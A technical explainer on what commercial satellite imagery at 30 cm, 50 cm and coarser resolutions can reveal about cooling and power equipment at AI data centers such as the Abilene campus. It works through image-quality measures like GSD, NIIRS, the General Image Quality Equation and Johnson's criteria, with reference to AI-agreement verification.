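# What Commercial Satellite Imagery Can and Cannot Show of Data-Center Equipment

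## What equipment stands outside an AI data center, and how large is it?

An AI data center is a building or campus full of chips that companies use to train and run AI models. The largest campuses draw close to a gigawatt of electricity, roughly the output of a big nuclear reactor, and nearly all of that energy becomes heat. Some machines bring the power in and others carry the heat out. Many of them need open air, so they stand in yards beside the buildings or on the roofs, where satellites can photograph them. Private companies sell these photographs to the public. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* puts the price of a recent, sharp image at hundreds to several thousand dollars.

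Outsiders count the equipment to estimate a site's power, which owners often don't disclose. Engineers size the cooling for the heat that the computers give off, so the number and size of the cooling units indicate the IT power, which is the electricity available to the computers, excluding cooling and losses. *Methodology*, by the research organization Epoch AI, describes one public effort of this kind, which combines images, permits and company statements in a database covering an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity. Permits sometimes contain the same information as images, but they describe plans that can change, and some local governments don't post them online. An image of chillers on their concrete pads is evidence of what has been installed.

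Governments may also want these numbers if they sign agreements to limit AI development and need to check each other's compliance. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, list ten verification methods, starting with remote sensing. They expect satellites with sub-meter resolution to pick out specialized cooling units. As a precedent, they cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, which uses satellite images to evaluate what states report about their nuclear activities. Other researchers give imagery a smaller role. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, base their scheme on six other layers, including security features inside the chips and whistleblower programs, and mention satellite images only as a less robust supplement. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International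 Agreements About AI Development*, would rather track chips through the supply chain than rely on spotting secret data centers. Their doubt is mostly about finding undeclared sites, so it does not rule out the more modest task of counting chillers at a known site.

### Some terms for satellite images

A satellite image is a grid of pixels, each a small square of a single color. Ground sample distance (GSD) is the width of ground that one pixel covers, so each pixel of "30 cm imagery" shows a patch about 30 cm on a side. Optical imaging records sunlight reflected by the ground and looks like a photograph taken from above. Radar imaging sends out microwave pulses and builds a picture from their echoes. It works day or night and through cloud. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) is the type of radar imaging that produces fine detail.

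A satellite seldom passes directly over its target. The off-nadir angle is the angle at the satellite between straight down and the line to the target. Revisit is the time between chances to image a site. Tasking means ordering a satellite to take a new image rather than buying one from the archive.

In this report, detecting an object means seeing that something is there, identifying it means saying what it is, and counting means telling the units apart well enough to say how many there are. An analyst may detect a pale strip along a wall and identify it as cooling equipment without being able to tell whether it holds nine chillers or twelve.

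### A walk round the campus

From above, data centers and warehouses both look like large flat roofs. Epoch AI identifies data centers by a combination of cooling equipment outside the building or on its roof, a row of backup generators along its side, and a nearby electrical substation. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a building with a data center's footprint but only trucks and loading areas around its edges is probably a warehouse.

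The campus that OpenAI uses in Abilene, Texas, has all three features. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* lists eight buildings with 103 MW of IT power each, 824 MW in total, and estimates that the last two began operating around November 1, 2026. Each building contains data halls, the rooms where the computers sit, but analysts often call the whole building a data hall. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2025) lists Building 3 as a single story of about 484,960 square feet (45,000 square meters), the area of a square 212 m on a side. Such roofs are usually pale to reflect sunlight.

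Roof area is a poor guide to the floor area of a multistory data center. In Santa Clara, California, where land is scarce, the California Energy Commission reviewed a four-story data center of about 244,000 square feet. If its floors are equal in size, its roof is about an eighth the size of the one in Abilene.

#### Cooling

SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Anatomy Part 2 Cooling Systems* describes how heat leaves an ordinary air-cooled hall. Fans inside the servers blow hot air into the room, indoor cooling units transfer the heat to a loop of water or another fluid, and chillers or cooling towers release it outdoors. AI halls increasingly pipe liquid to the chips, but they still have to release the heat outdoors.

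Crusoe, the company that built the Abilene campus, reports in *An inside look at the Abilene AI data center* that heat leaves the site through air-cooled chillers. An air-cooled chiller works like a refrigerator. A refrigerant takes heat from the water loop, a compressor squeezes the refrigerant until it is hotter than the outside air, and fans pull air across the hot coils and blow it upward. From above, the machine is a long box with two rows of small fans. Abilene's chillers have 24 fans each and stand in rows beside the halls.

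Air-cooled chillers need open space above their fans, which leaves them exposed to view from above. Trane's *Ascend Air-Cooled Chiller* (2026), a catalog from a large American manufacturer, rules out any roof or other structure over the unit, because it would cause the chiller to draw its own hot exhaust back in. Walls around the unit should rise no higher than the tops of the fans.

In the same catalog, every fan is 953 mm across. The smallest model has 8 fans and is 5.9 m long, and the largest has 22 fans and is 15.8 m long. The lengths and fan counts imply that the fans stand in pairs across the box and that each additional pair adds 1.34 m, leaving about 0.39 m of metal deck between fans along the row. A 24-fan chiller on the same pattern would be about 17 m long. That is a fair guess for the chillers at Abilene, though their maker may use other proportions. Trane's *High-Performance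 Chillers for High-Density Data Centers* (2025) gives a width of 100.5 inches (2.55 m) and a height of 105 inches (2.67 m). Airedale by Modine's *TurboChill DCS* data sheet gives a similar figure, 87 inches (2.2 m), labeled W.

Counting fans is an uncertain way to identify a chiller model in the Trane catalog. The company puts 22 fans on chillers of 380, 450, 500 and 550 nominal tons (a ton of cooling is about 3.5 kW), so machines with the same number of fans can differ in capacity by up to 45%. It also sells smaller models with two or four extra fans that look like the others but serve only "free cooling", in which cold outside air chills the loop with little or no help from the compressor.

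Chillers may also go on the roof. Epoch AI's *Fluidstack Lake Mariner* notes 17 cooling units on top of a building whose shell was still under construction.

A dry cooler has coils and fans but, unlike a chiller, no compressor, so it cannot make its fluid colder than the outside air. In a satellite image, both look like long boxes with fans on top, and telling them apart may take a drone photograph or a permit. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI first mistook a set of air-cooled condensers, which are similar to dry coolers, for cooling towers.

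A cooling tower evaporates water into a stream of air, which carries off far more heat per fan than air-cooled equipment does, and its fans are correspondingly large. A Google building in Omaha has seven towers with two fans each, and every fan is 5.5 m across, according to Epoch AI. Each fan covers 33 times the area of a Trane chiller fan. Towers also serve water-cooled chillers, which are usually indoors, so the towers may be the only visible part of the system. Some sites use both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers, as the Federation of American Scientists found at xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis, Tennessee.

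Packaged rooftop units hold a whole air-conditioning system in one box on the roof, and ducts carry the cold air down into the building. Offices, shops and warehouses also have them, so a few on a roof are weak evidence of a data center. Some AI data centers have no obvious cooling equipment. Amazon's standard design has no obvious fans outside, but Epoch AI estimates that one such building can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects the design to become less viable as chips use more power in the same space.

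#### Power

Backup generators start when the main supply fails. Most burn diesel, and each sits in a steel enclosure about the size of a shipping container. The dealer Thompson Machinery lists an enclosure for a Caterpillar 3516C generator at 546 inches long and 105.2 inches wide, or 13.9 by 2.7 m. It is 4.2 or 5.0 m high, depending on the level of soundproofing. Some enclosures have exhaust stacks on top, though this model's muffler is inside.

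An 18-fan Trane chiller is 13.1 m long and about 2.6 m wide, so its outline is almost the same as the generator's, and both stand in rows beside the hall. Only the fans on top of the chiller, and perhaps the longer shadow of the taller generator, distinguish them. The Federation of American Scientists uses the absence of fans to tell generators from chillers.

Generators may also be grouped in a separate yard. A plan for a data center in Pittsburg, California, listed in CEQAnet, the state's database of environmental reviews, places 37 generators of 3 MW each in a yard on the west side of the building. Generators are harder to count from above at the Walsh data center in Santa Clara, where the California Energy Commission describes 32 generators of 3 MW each, stacked on two levels. If each upper unit is directly above a lower one, even a perfect image from straight overhead would show only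 16.

Gas turbines, which resemble jet engines, burn natural gas to turn a generator and can supply a site day and night. The Federation of American Scientists identifies them by their round exhaust stacks, the square air-inlet filters beside the stacks, and their arrangement in a row with every unit facing the same way. An application filed with the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality for the Abilene site covers five General Electric LM2500 turbines of 34.1 MW each. In an image from September 2025, Epoch AI saw five turbines in place beside Building 2 and five more under construction.

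Power from the grid arrives at a substation, where transformers step the voltage down for the site. In the United States this is usually an open gray yard. Steel frames called gantries hold up the incoming lines, metal bars called busbars carry the current, and the transformers look like large blocks among them. A yard without transformers is probably a switchyard, which routes power without changing its voltage. Abilene has a 200 MW substation and a newer 1 GW one. Substations elsewhere may be indoors. Epoch AI reports that Chinese substations often sit inside a rectangular building with cables coming out, and the Federation of American Scientists finds indoor substations in the United Arab Emirates, where the heat is a reason to enclose them.

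The remaining equipment is small and easy to miss. Switchgear, the switches and breakers that direct current and cut it off in a fault, often comes in a plain metal housing. Pad-mounted transformers, which are steel cabinets on concrete slabs, lower the voltage for the last time close to the hall. Cables connect all this equipment. Plans for the Bowers data center in Santa Clara, also in CEQAnet, include switchgear and cabling between the generator yard and the building, as well as a 72 MVA substation next to the site (an MVA is roughly a megawatt). Where cables run underground, satellite images can show their route only while the trench is open or the disturbed soil is still visible.

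### Dimensions

If the last column below names an organization, the figure comes from a data sheet or official filing. Figures marked "rough" are general engineering estimates that don't come from a particular data sheet. They indicate an object's scale but are too imprecise for detailed calculations.

| Item | Length × width (m) | Height (m) | Fan diameter (m) | Space to next unit | Usual position | Basis |
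|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data hall, Abilene Building 3 | 45,000 m² on one story | – | – | – | Middle of the site | Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation |
| Air-cooled chiller | 5.9 × 2.55 (8 fans) to 15.8 × 2.55 (22 fans) | 2.7 | 0.95 | 1.8 to 4.3 m | Rows beside the hall, or on the roof | Trane |
| Dry cooler | 3–13 × 1–2.5 | 2–3 | 0.8–0.9 | Similar to chillers | Beside the hall, or on the roof | Rough |
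| Cooling tower with two fans | At least 11 × 5.5 | – | 5.5 | Often none, in blocks | Beside the hall | Epoch AI for the fans |
| Packaged rooftop unit | 3–15 × 2–3 | 2–3 | Under 1 | Varies | Roof | Rough |
| Backup generator | 13.9 × 2.7 | 4.2 or 5.0 | None visible | Room for doors to open | Row beside the hall, or a separate yard | Thompson Machinery |
| Gas turbine set, about 30 MW | 15–20 × 3–4, without filter and stack | – | – | Several meters | Separate power yard | Rough |
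| Substation transformer | 5–10 × 3–6 | 4–8 | Small or none | Several meters | Substation | Rough |
| Pad-mounted transformer | 2 × 2 | 2 | None | Varies | Along the hall's wall | Rough |
| Switchgear housing | 5–15 × 3–4 | 3–4 | None | Varies | Between substation or generators and hall | Rough |
| Cable trench | About 1 wide, any length | – | – | – | Between substation, yards and halls | Rough |

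The tower's outline is a lower bound, because two 5.5 m fans side by side need at least 11 m. The chiller spacing is also calculated, from Trane's clearance guidance. Trane asks for 0.9 m of clear ground on one long side of a chiller and 2.2 m on the other, where workers slide out the coils. It considers double the clearance of a single unit generally adequate between neighboring chillers, which gives 1.8 to 4.3 m depending on which sides face each other. Owners short of land can place the rows closer together, and Trane publishes a separate bulletin for them.

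To count chillers, an analyst needs to see the strip of ground between them, which is a couple of meters wide when they are comfortably spaced. Counting the fans on a chiller requires seeing the 0.39 m of deck between fans.

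## How does pixel size decide what can be seen?

GSD is not the size of the smallest object an image can show. A 30 cm image will not necessarily show the 0.39 m of deck between two chiller fans, even though the deck is wider than a pixel. Each pixel records the average brightness of its patch of ground, and the grid of pixels falls on the chiller at random. In about 30% of positions, a pixel lands wholly on the deck. In the rest, every pixel that touches the deck also takes in part of a fan, so the deck looks fainter than it is. Blur in the telescope weakens it further. Yet a painted line only 10 cm wide can show up plainly in the same image.

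*Automated Aerial Animal Detection When Spatial Resolution Conditions Are Varied* (2021) calculates GSD from geometry as GSD = pA/f, where p is the width of a pixel on the sensor, A is the altitude and f is the focal length. For example, a satellite 600 km up with 8-micrometer pixels and a 16 m focal length has a GSD of 30 cm. The formula does not account for the sharpness of the optics, the light in the scene or the noise in the sensor. *Image Quality*, a reference page from the Committee on Earth Observation Satellites (CEOS), treats quality as the combined result of blur, noise, sampling and later processing.

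### Sampling

A row of fans is a repeating pattern of dark openings and paler deck. A sensor needs at least two pixels per repeat to record it, one for the dark part and one for the light part. This minimum is the Nyquist limit. The fans in Trane's catalog repeat every 1.34 m, so counting them requires a GSD of 67 cm or smaller.

Two pixels per repeat are enough only when they line up with the pattern. If the pixel grid shifts by half a pixel, each pixel covers equal amounts of dark and light, and an evenly striped pattern turns into uniform gray. With three pixels per repeat, some contrast remains wherever the grid falls, so three is a more realistic minimum. For the fans, that means a GSD of about 45 cm.

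Pixels that are too coarse can also produce a false pattern, an effect called aliasing. At a GSD of 1 m, fans that repeat every 1.34 m would appear as a faint pattern that repeats every 3.9 m. A row of 11 fans would look like about four larger objects.

### Blur

Light spreads slightly as it passes through a telescope's opening, so even a perfect mirror turns a point of light into a small disk. The finest pattern the telescope can resolve repeats every λA/D on the ground, where λ is the wavelength, A is the satellite's altitude and D is the mirror's diameter. For green light and a 1.1 m mirror at 600 km, this is 30 cm, and patterns close to the limit appear with almost no contrast. Satellite vibration, flaws in the optics and the atmosphere add more blur.

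Designers use a ratio called optical Q, equal to λf/(Dp), to compare the limits of the optics and the pixels. In the example above, Q is 1. Lowering Q gives a crisper image with less noise, but Jaffe, Zelinski and Sakla (2019), in *Remote Sensor Design for Visual Recognition with Convolutional Neural Networks*, warn that it eventually causes aliasing. At a Q of 2, the optics block every pattern that is too fine for the pixels, but the image looks softer when an analyst zooms in. A manufacturer could fit the same telescope with pixels half as wide and advertise a GSD of 15 cm, but the telescope still couldn't resolve patterns that repeat at intervals shorter than 30 cm.

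Researchers use sharp edges on the ground to measure the blur in images from orbiting satellites. *Analysing the Relationship between Spatial Resolution, Sharpness and Signal-to-Noise Ratio* sorts images by the width of the blur, measured at half its peak height. An image is aliased if that width is below one pixel, balanced if it is between one and two, and blurry if it is above two. A 30 cm image at the blurry end of the balanced range smears a thin line over about 60 cm, so two satellites with the same GSD can differ noticeably in the detail they show.

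### Noise, contrast and shadow

Every pixel also contains random noise, partly because light arrives as individual photons and partly because the electronics are imperfect. An edge is visible only if the difference in brightness across it stands out from this noise. Smaller pixels make that harder because each one collects less light. A 30 cm patch of ground has 36% of the area of a 50 cm patch, so it sends 36% as much light to the same mirror in the same exposure.

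Contrast depends on materials as well as the camera. A pale chiller on pale concrete may have a weak outline even in a sharp image, while the dark fan openings on top stand out. Shadows can add contrast that the materials lack. When the sun is 30° above the horizon and shines across the rows, a chiller 2.67 m high casts a shadow 4.6 m long, enough to darken the whole gap between chillers at Trane's recommended spacing. These shadows make the chillers easier to tell apart but hide anything standing in the gap.

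Shadows also show height. At the same sun angle, a generator 5.0 m tall casts a shadow 8.7 m long on open ground, about 4 m longer than the chiller's.

### Ground resolved distance

Ground resolved distance (GRD) measures the detail visible in an image. *Resolution requirements and the Johnson criteria revisited* (Leachtenauer, 2003) defines it as the width on the ground of one bar plus one space in the finest bar pattern an observer can separate. Each bar and space pair needs at least two pixels, so the GRD is at least twice the ground sample distance (GSD), and blur, noise or weak contrast make it larger. Vendors usually advertise the GSD, so an image sold as "30 cm" usually has a GRD of 60 cm at best.

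GRD is the smallest separation at which two objects can be told apart, but a single isolated object can be detected even if it is much smaller than that. Suppose white paint reflects 50% of the light and asphalt 10%. A painted line 10 cm wide fills a third of a 30 cm pixel and raises its average to 23%, more than double that of bare asphalt. The line also brightens a long row of neighboring pixels, which the eye connects.

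An analyst can't determine the line's width from the pixel values, because a wider line in duller paint would give the same average. Two thin lines inside one pixel would look like one. Pipes and cable trenches may therefore be detectable in images far too coarse for counting them.

### A scale based on tasks

The National Imagery Interpretability Rating Scale (NIIRS) rates an image from 0 to 9 by what a trained analyst can do with it. The US government's Imagery Resolution Assessments and Reporting Standards Committee developed it in the 1970s. For example, the analyst can tell a sedan from a station wagon at level 6 and detect windshield wipers at level 8.

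The Federation of American Scientists' *National Image Interpretability Rating Scales* matches each level to a range of ground resolved distance (GRD). Level 6 covers 0.40 to 0.75 m, level 5 covers 0.75 to 1.2 m, and level 2 covers 4.5 to 9.0 m. If the GRD is twice the ground sample distance (GSD), the best possible ratings are level 6 for 30 cm imagery, level 5 for 50 cm imagery and level 2 for 3 m imagery.

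The committee's *Civil NIIRS Reference Guide* adds tasks for civilian users and gives each a decimal rating, derived statistically from analysts' evaluations. One task at 3.3 is "Count all large free-standing smokestacks and/or cooling towers at major power plants." The largest towers at power plants are around 100 m across at the base, while the two-fan towers beside a data center may be only 11 m long, so this rating doesn't directly apply to data centers. The guide also rates identifying a small transformer yard in a residential neighborhood at 3.8. "Small" means less than a quarter of an acre, the area of a square about 32 m on a side, and the task is to identify the yard, not to count the transformers in it.

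None of the guide's additional tasks mentions chillers, backup generators or rooftop cooling units. The farming task of distinguishing livestock trailers from ordinary box trailers is a closer match to telling a chiller from a generator. The two kinds of trailer have similar outlines, so an analyst has to look for smaller features. The guide rates that task at 5.8, two levels above the transformer yard.

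### The General Image Quality Equation

Analysts can rate an image by eye, but engineers need to predict the rating before they build a satellite. They use the General Image Quality Equation, a formula fitted to analysts' ratings of real images. The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency released version 5 in 2015. Valenzuela and Reyes (2019), in *Comparative Study of the Different Versions of the General Image Quality Equation*, give it for a GSD in meters:

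NIIRS = 4.274 − 3.32 log₁₀(GSD) + 3.32 [1 − exp(−1.9/SNR)] log₁₀(RER) − 2.0 [log₁₀(RER)]⁴ − 1.8/SNR

Relative edge response (RER) measures sharpness. Across a perfectly sharp boundary between dark and light, brightness would jump from 0 to 1 at once. RER is the share of the change from 0 to 1 that occurs within one pixel, centered on the edge. NASA's *Edge Response and NIIRS Estimates for Commercial Remote Sensing Satellites* describes measuring RER for satellites in orbit, using edge targets on the ground.

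SNR stands for signal-to-noise ratio, but Valenzuela and Reyes point out that the name is misleading. The equation uses the difference in signal between two fairly dark surfaces, one reflecting 15% of the light and the other 7%, divided by the noise. This value can be several times smaller than an ordinary signal-to-noise ratio, so a user who enters the ordinary figure will get a rating that is too high.

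The example below uses a 30 cm image with an RER of 0.41 and an SNR of 10.6, the averages for the images the agency used to fit version 5.

| Term | What it represents | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 4.274 | Rating of a perfectly sharp, noiseless image with a GSD of 1 m | +4.27 |
| −3.32 log₁₀(GSD) | Pixel size | +1.74 |
| 3.32 [1 − exp(−1.9/SNR)] log₁₀(RER) | Blur, which costs more in a noisy image because sharpening also amplifies noise | −0.21 |
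| −2.0 [log₁₀(RER)]⁴ | Extra penalty for heavy blur | −0.04 |
| −1.8/SNR | Noise | −0.17 |
| Total | | About 5.6 |

Because the coefficient is 3.32, each doubling of the GSD lowers the rating by one level. With the other terms fixed, going from 30 to 50 cm reduces the rating by 3.32 × log₁₀(50/30), or about 0.7 of a level, which brings the example down to 4.8. Going from 30 cm to 3 m reduces it by about 3.3 levels, which brings the example down to 2.3. Even with perfect sharpness and no noise, a 30 cm image cannot rate above 6.0.

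Noise can matter as much as the step from 30 to 50 cm. The SNR of the images used for version 5 ranged from 4.1 to 26.7. A 30 cm image at the noisy end of that range scores 5.0, while a 50 cm image at the clean end scores 5.1. An analyst may therefore do as well with a clear 50 cm image as with a 30 cm image taken through haze or in weak winter light. Blur has a smaller effect, changing the score by about a quarter of a level across the range of RER in the same images.

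Solving the equation for GSD gives the approximate pixel size each civil task requires. The table uses the same average sharpness and noise as the example.

| Task in the *Civil NIIRS Reference Guide* | Rating | GSD (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Detect ground clearing for a large new facility | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Count large smokestacks or cooling towers at power plants | 3.3 | 1.5 |
| Distinguish individual railcars in a train | 3.7 | 1.1 |
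| Identify a small transformer yard | 3.8 | 1.0 |
| Detect power-line towers | 3.8 | 1.0 |
| Identify painted lines on roads and parking lots | 5.1 | 0.42 |
| Detect ditches less than 1 m wide | 5.3 | 0.37 |
| Tell livestock trailers from box trailers | 5.8 | 0.26 |
| Identify pole-mounted transformers | 6.4 | 0.17 |
| Count ceramic insulators on wires at a switching yard | 7.9 | 0.06 |

Painted lines are often about 10 cm wide, a quarter of the pixel size listed in their row of the table, which is consistent with the calculation above for thin objects.

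These pixel sizes are approximate. Valenzuela and Reyes put the equation's standard error at about 0.3 of a level, which corresponds to an error of roughly 23% in GSD. The agency fitted version 5 to only 49 images, all taken from aircraft, with GSDs between 0.08 and 1.4 m, so the result for 3 m imagery is an extrapolation.

The task ratings are uncertain too. The civil guide advises against reading much into differences of 0.1 or 0.2. *What is NIIRS?* (2024), by the satellite company Albedo, reports that some entries on the scale were off by between −0.5 and +1.5 levels. An error of 1.5 levels would change the required GSD by a factor of 2.8. Published image ratings can also be disputed. Operators in a study by Kim, Kim and Kim rated four QuickBird satellite images 0.6 to 0.8 of a level below the ratings supplied with them, though the operators may have lacked experience.

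A quoted rating means little unless the reader knows which version of the equation produced it. *Analysis of the general image quality equation* (Thurman and Fienup, 2008) found that versions 3 and 4 sometimes give significantly different results. Version 3 gives ratings about 0.3 of a level higher, which Valenzuela and Reyes call "an attractive property for image marketing purposes."

NIIRS also rates images by what human analysts can do with them, and software may have different requirements. Jaffe and colleagues simulated images from a range of sensors and trained neural networks to recognize 35 kinds of site and structure in them. The networks' accuracy did not follow the equation's predictions for people. A NIIRS rating is therefore weak evidence of how well software could count chillers.

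### Johnson's criteria

NIIRS rates a whole image, whereas Johnson's criteria specify how much detail is needed across a single object. John Johnson, a scientist at a US Army laboratory, published them in 1958. According to Leachtenauer, Johnson showed observers military targets through electro-optical viewing devices and increased the distance until they could barely perform each task. He placed a pattern of bars in the same view and found the finest one they could resolve at that distance. The requirement for each task was the number of bar-and-space pairs, or cycles, from that pattern that would fit across the target's narrowest side.

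| Johnson's term | What the observer can say | Cycles | Approximate pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | A military vehicle is there | 1.0 ± 0.25 | 2 |
| Recognition | It is a tank, not a truck | 4.0 ± 0.8 | 8 |
| Identification | It is an M-48 tank | 6.4 ± 1.5 | 13 |

Johnson's "recognition" is closer to what this report calls identifying, and his "identification" corresponds to naming the model. The conversion to pixels assumes two pixels per cycle, which Leachtenauer considers a crude approximation.

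The criteria give the detail needed for a 50% success rate. For other rates, Leachtenauer gives the formula P = r^E/(1 + r^E), where r is the number of cycles available divided by the number in the table, and E = 2.7 + 0.7r. A chiller 2.55 m wide spans 8.5 pixels at 30 cm, or 4.25 cycles, which gives a 55% chance of recognition. A 90% chance requires 7 cycles, which means a GSD of about 18 cm.

That estimate is probably too pessimistic for a chiller at a known data center. The analyst already expects cooling equipment and can see dozens of identical units in a row, whereas Johnson's observers had to judge single targets. *History and Evolution of the Johnson Criteria* (Sjaardema, Smith and Birch, 2015) concludes that the original criteria no longer reflect current research, which accounts for factors such as weather and what else is in the scene.

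Leachtenauer himself objects that the overall size of an object is often the wrong thing to measure. In a study of 16 types of military aircraft seen from above, observers could identify some at a GRD of 16 feet (4.9 m) but needed 2 feet (0.6 m) for others. The number of resolution lines needed across the aircraft ranged from 3 to 44. Identification depended on the size of the feature that distinguished one type from another. The problem is worse from above because a vehicle seen from the side often has a distinctive outline, while an analyst looking down has to rely on details inside the outline.

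To tell a chiller from a backup generator, an analyst needs to see the fans. Leachtenauer and Boucek asked observers about details in aerial photographs, such as the number of engines on an aircraft and the location of roof vents. The observers needed one to two cycles across the relevant detail. For a fan 0.95 m across, that means two to four pixels, or a GSD between 24 and 48 cm. This is better evidence than Johnson's figures for whole vehicles, because the task resembles the analyst's and the view is from the air. The upper end is also close to the 45 cm required for three pixels per fan repeat.

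### Sharpened and "15 cm HD" images

Native resolution is the GSD at which the sensor recorded the image. The delivered file may have a different pixel size, because software can resample an image to any grid by blending neighboring pixels. *Analysing the Relationship between Spatial Resolution, Sharpness and Signal-to-Noise Ratio* lists a color image that the KOMPSAT-3 satellite recorded at 3.77 m and the supplier delivered with 2 m pixels. Resampling to smaller pixels adds no information about the ground.

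Many satellites record a sharp gray image and a coarser color one, which software merges in a process called pan-sharpening. The same study lists WorldView-3 color images with native GSDs of 1.24 m or more, while the satellite's gray images reach about 30 cm. In a merged 30 cm image, the outline of a fan comes from the fine pixels, but its color comes from a patch wider than the fan.

Sharpening software increases the contrast between each pixel and its neighbors, which makes edges steeper and can help an analyst see a gap that the optics have blurred. It also amplifies noise and can create false bright or dark rims along edges. In an example from Valenzuela and Reyes, a sharpening filter raises the RER from 0.34 to 0.92 and multiplies the noise by six. Some manufacturers have claimed that sharpening can raise an image's rating by as much as one NIIRS level. Valenzuela and Reyes conclude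 that version 4 of the equation, which many people still use, overstates the benefit. Version 5 starts from the raw image and assumes that the analyst will sharpen it well, so adding a bonus for sharpening would count the benefit twice.

Vendors also sell "15 cm HD" images, which software makes from 30 cm originals. One method, super-resolution, uses a neural network trained on pairs of coarse and fine images to add the fine details that most likely accompany the coarse patterns in a new image. The quality equation uses the native GSD, which is still 30 cm, so entering 15 cm would wrongly raise the image's rating by a full level.

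Super-resolution can still help software find objects. Shermeyer and Van Etten (2018), in *The Effects of Super-Resolution on Object Detection Performance in Satellite Imagery*, tested it on 1,415 square kilometers of 30 cm WorldView-3 images. They blurred and shrank the images to simulate four coarser resolutions, then trained detectors to find boats, cars, trucks and two sizes of aircraft. They scored the detectors by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a detector misses objects or reports false ones. The score dropped from 0.53 at 30 cm to 0.11 at 4.8 m. Enhancing the 30 cm images to 15 cm improved the score by 13 to 36%, and enhancing coarser images helped less.

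The test gives some support to using enhanced images for automatic searches, but it offers little evidence about counting chiller fans. The smallest class of object, small vehicles, averaged 4.7 m in size, about five times the width of a fan. Shermeyer and Van Etten also had no native 15 cm satellite images against which to check the added detail. They trained their networks on image pairs in which the finer image was 30 cm, then applied the same kind of enhancement to reach 15 cm. A network trained on other scenes could draw a neat row with the wrong number of fans.

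The usual scores for super-resolution may not catch such errors. *Super-Resolving Beyond Satellite Hardware Using Realistically Degraded Images* (2021) tested a network on images with different amounts of simulated degradation. The peak signal-to-noise ratio, a standard measure of how closely a restored image matches the original pixel by pixel, barely changed with the amount of degradation. The paper describes the measure as too simple, since the information lost should depend on both GSD and GRD. An analyst who uses a "15 cm HD" image to count equipment should therefore check the count against the 30 cm original, and treat any fan or gap that appears only in the enhanced version as a guess.

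## What can be counted at 30 cm, and what is lost at 50 cm?

If the sky is clear, the satellite is nearly overhead and the analyst already knows the site is a data center, a 50 cm image still shows most of the outdoor machines as separate boxes that the analyst can count. The main loss is the detail on top of the boxes, especially the fans on air-cooled chillers. The fans matter because Epoch AI uses their number to estimate a chiller's cooling capacity, then uses that capacity to estimate the site's IT power.

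### The chillers at Abilene

If Abilene's 24-fan chillers follow the pattern in Trane's catalog, each is about 17 m long and 2.55 m wide, or 57 by 8.5 pixels at 30 cm and 34 by 5 pixels at 50 cm. Trane's guidance implies a gap of at least 1.8 m between neighboring chillers, which is six pixels at 30 cm and nearly four at 50 cm, so an analyst can count the chillers in either image.

The fans are much harder to count. On Trane's machines they repeat every 1.34 m, which gives 4.5 pixels per repeat at 30 cm and 2.7 at 50 cm. Another maker might fit 0.9 m fans every 1.2 m, which gives 4 pixels at 30 cm and 2.4 at 50 cm. Both layouts meet the realistic minimum of three pixels per repeat at 30 cm but miss it at 50 cm. At 2.7 pixels per repeat, three fans share about eight pixels, so one fan may appear as two dark pixels and the next as a single gray one. The resulting lumps in the row don't reliably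 match the fans.

Blur makes the difference larger. If the blur has the shape of a bell curve and the row of fans is treated as a smooth wave of light and dark, the share of contrast that survives is

exp[−3.56 (w/P)²]

where w is the width of the blur at half its peak height and P is the distance between repeats. Applied to Trane's fans, the formula gives these results across the range of blur that counts as "balanced":

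| Width of blur | Contrast left at 30 cm | Contrast left at 50 cm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 84% | 61% |
| 1.5 pixels | 67% | 33% |
| 2 pixels | 49% | 14% |

A very sharp 50 cm image preserves more of the fans' contrast than a soft 30 cm one, although it has fewer pixels per fan. When both images have mid-range sharpness, the 50 cm image preserves half as much contrast as the 30 cm image, and haze or sensor noise can easily hide what remains.

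An analyst who can't separate the fans can still estimate their number from the chiller's length. Locating each end of the chiller to within one pixel gives its length to within 0.6 m at 30 cm and 1.0 m at 50 cm. Each extra pair of fans adds 1.34 m on the Trane pattern, so the length should give the right number of pairs at 30 cm and might be off by one pair at 50 cm. Averaging over a row of identical chillers reduces the error. The analyst has to know the maker, however, because fan spacing varies. A 17 m chiller has room for 24 fans at Trane's spacing but 28 if the pairs are 1.2 m apart.

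Analysts can track the installation of chillers just by counting them. Epoch AI judged that Building 4 at Abilene had about 80% of its chillers on January 15, 2026, while the buildings after it had few or none. A missing chiller leaves a space in the row at least 2.55 m wide, plus the normal spacing on either side, which is easy to see at 50 cm resolution.

### Two published rules

The Federation of American Scientists considers 50 cm imagery good enough to identify the typical features of a large data center, except the small fans on air-cooled chillers, which are generally distinct only in images finer than 30 cm. Epoch AI recommends imagery of 30 cm or finer for identifying cooling equipment, because it shows how many fans each unit has.

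Both organizations would therefore expect fans to be hard to count at 50 cm. They disagree about 30 cm, the best resolution that most buyers can get from a satellite. Epoch AI treats it as sufficient for counting fans, and the Federation treats it as slightly too coarse. The contrast figures above are compatible with either view. At 30 cm, a sharp image in strong sunlight should show the fans clearly, while a soft or hazy one may not.

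The Federation describes many small fans on the chillers at xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis, using an Airbus satellite image from October 19, 2025. So fans are visible in at least some satellite images, but the Federation doesn't say how many it could count on each chiller.

The agreement about 50 cm is weaker evidence than it looks. The Federation's author worked on Epoch AI's database as a research fellow and built on material from that project, so the two rules partly reflect the same experience with the same sites. Both are also rules of thumb. Stronger evidence would come from a test in which analysts counted the same chillers at both resolutions and compared their counts with the owner's inventory.

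### What aerial images add

Epoch AI illustrates its fan counts with close-ups of the chillers at Abilene and the cooling towers at Google's Omaha site. It credits both to Vexcel, which photographs the ground from aircraft, typically with pixels of roughly 7.5 to 20 cm. Its wider view of Abilene in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) comes from Airbus, which operates satellites. Epoch AI says it uses both satellite and aerial images but doesn't say which kind the close-ups are, so the clear rows of 24 fans are poor evidence of what a 30 cm satellite image would show.

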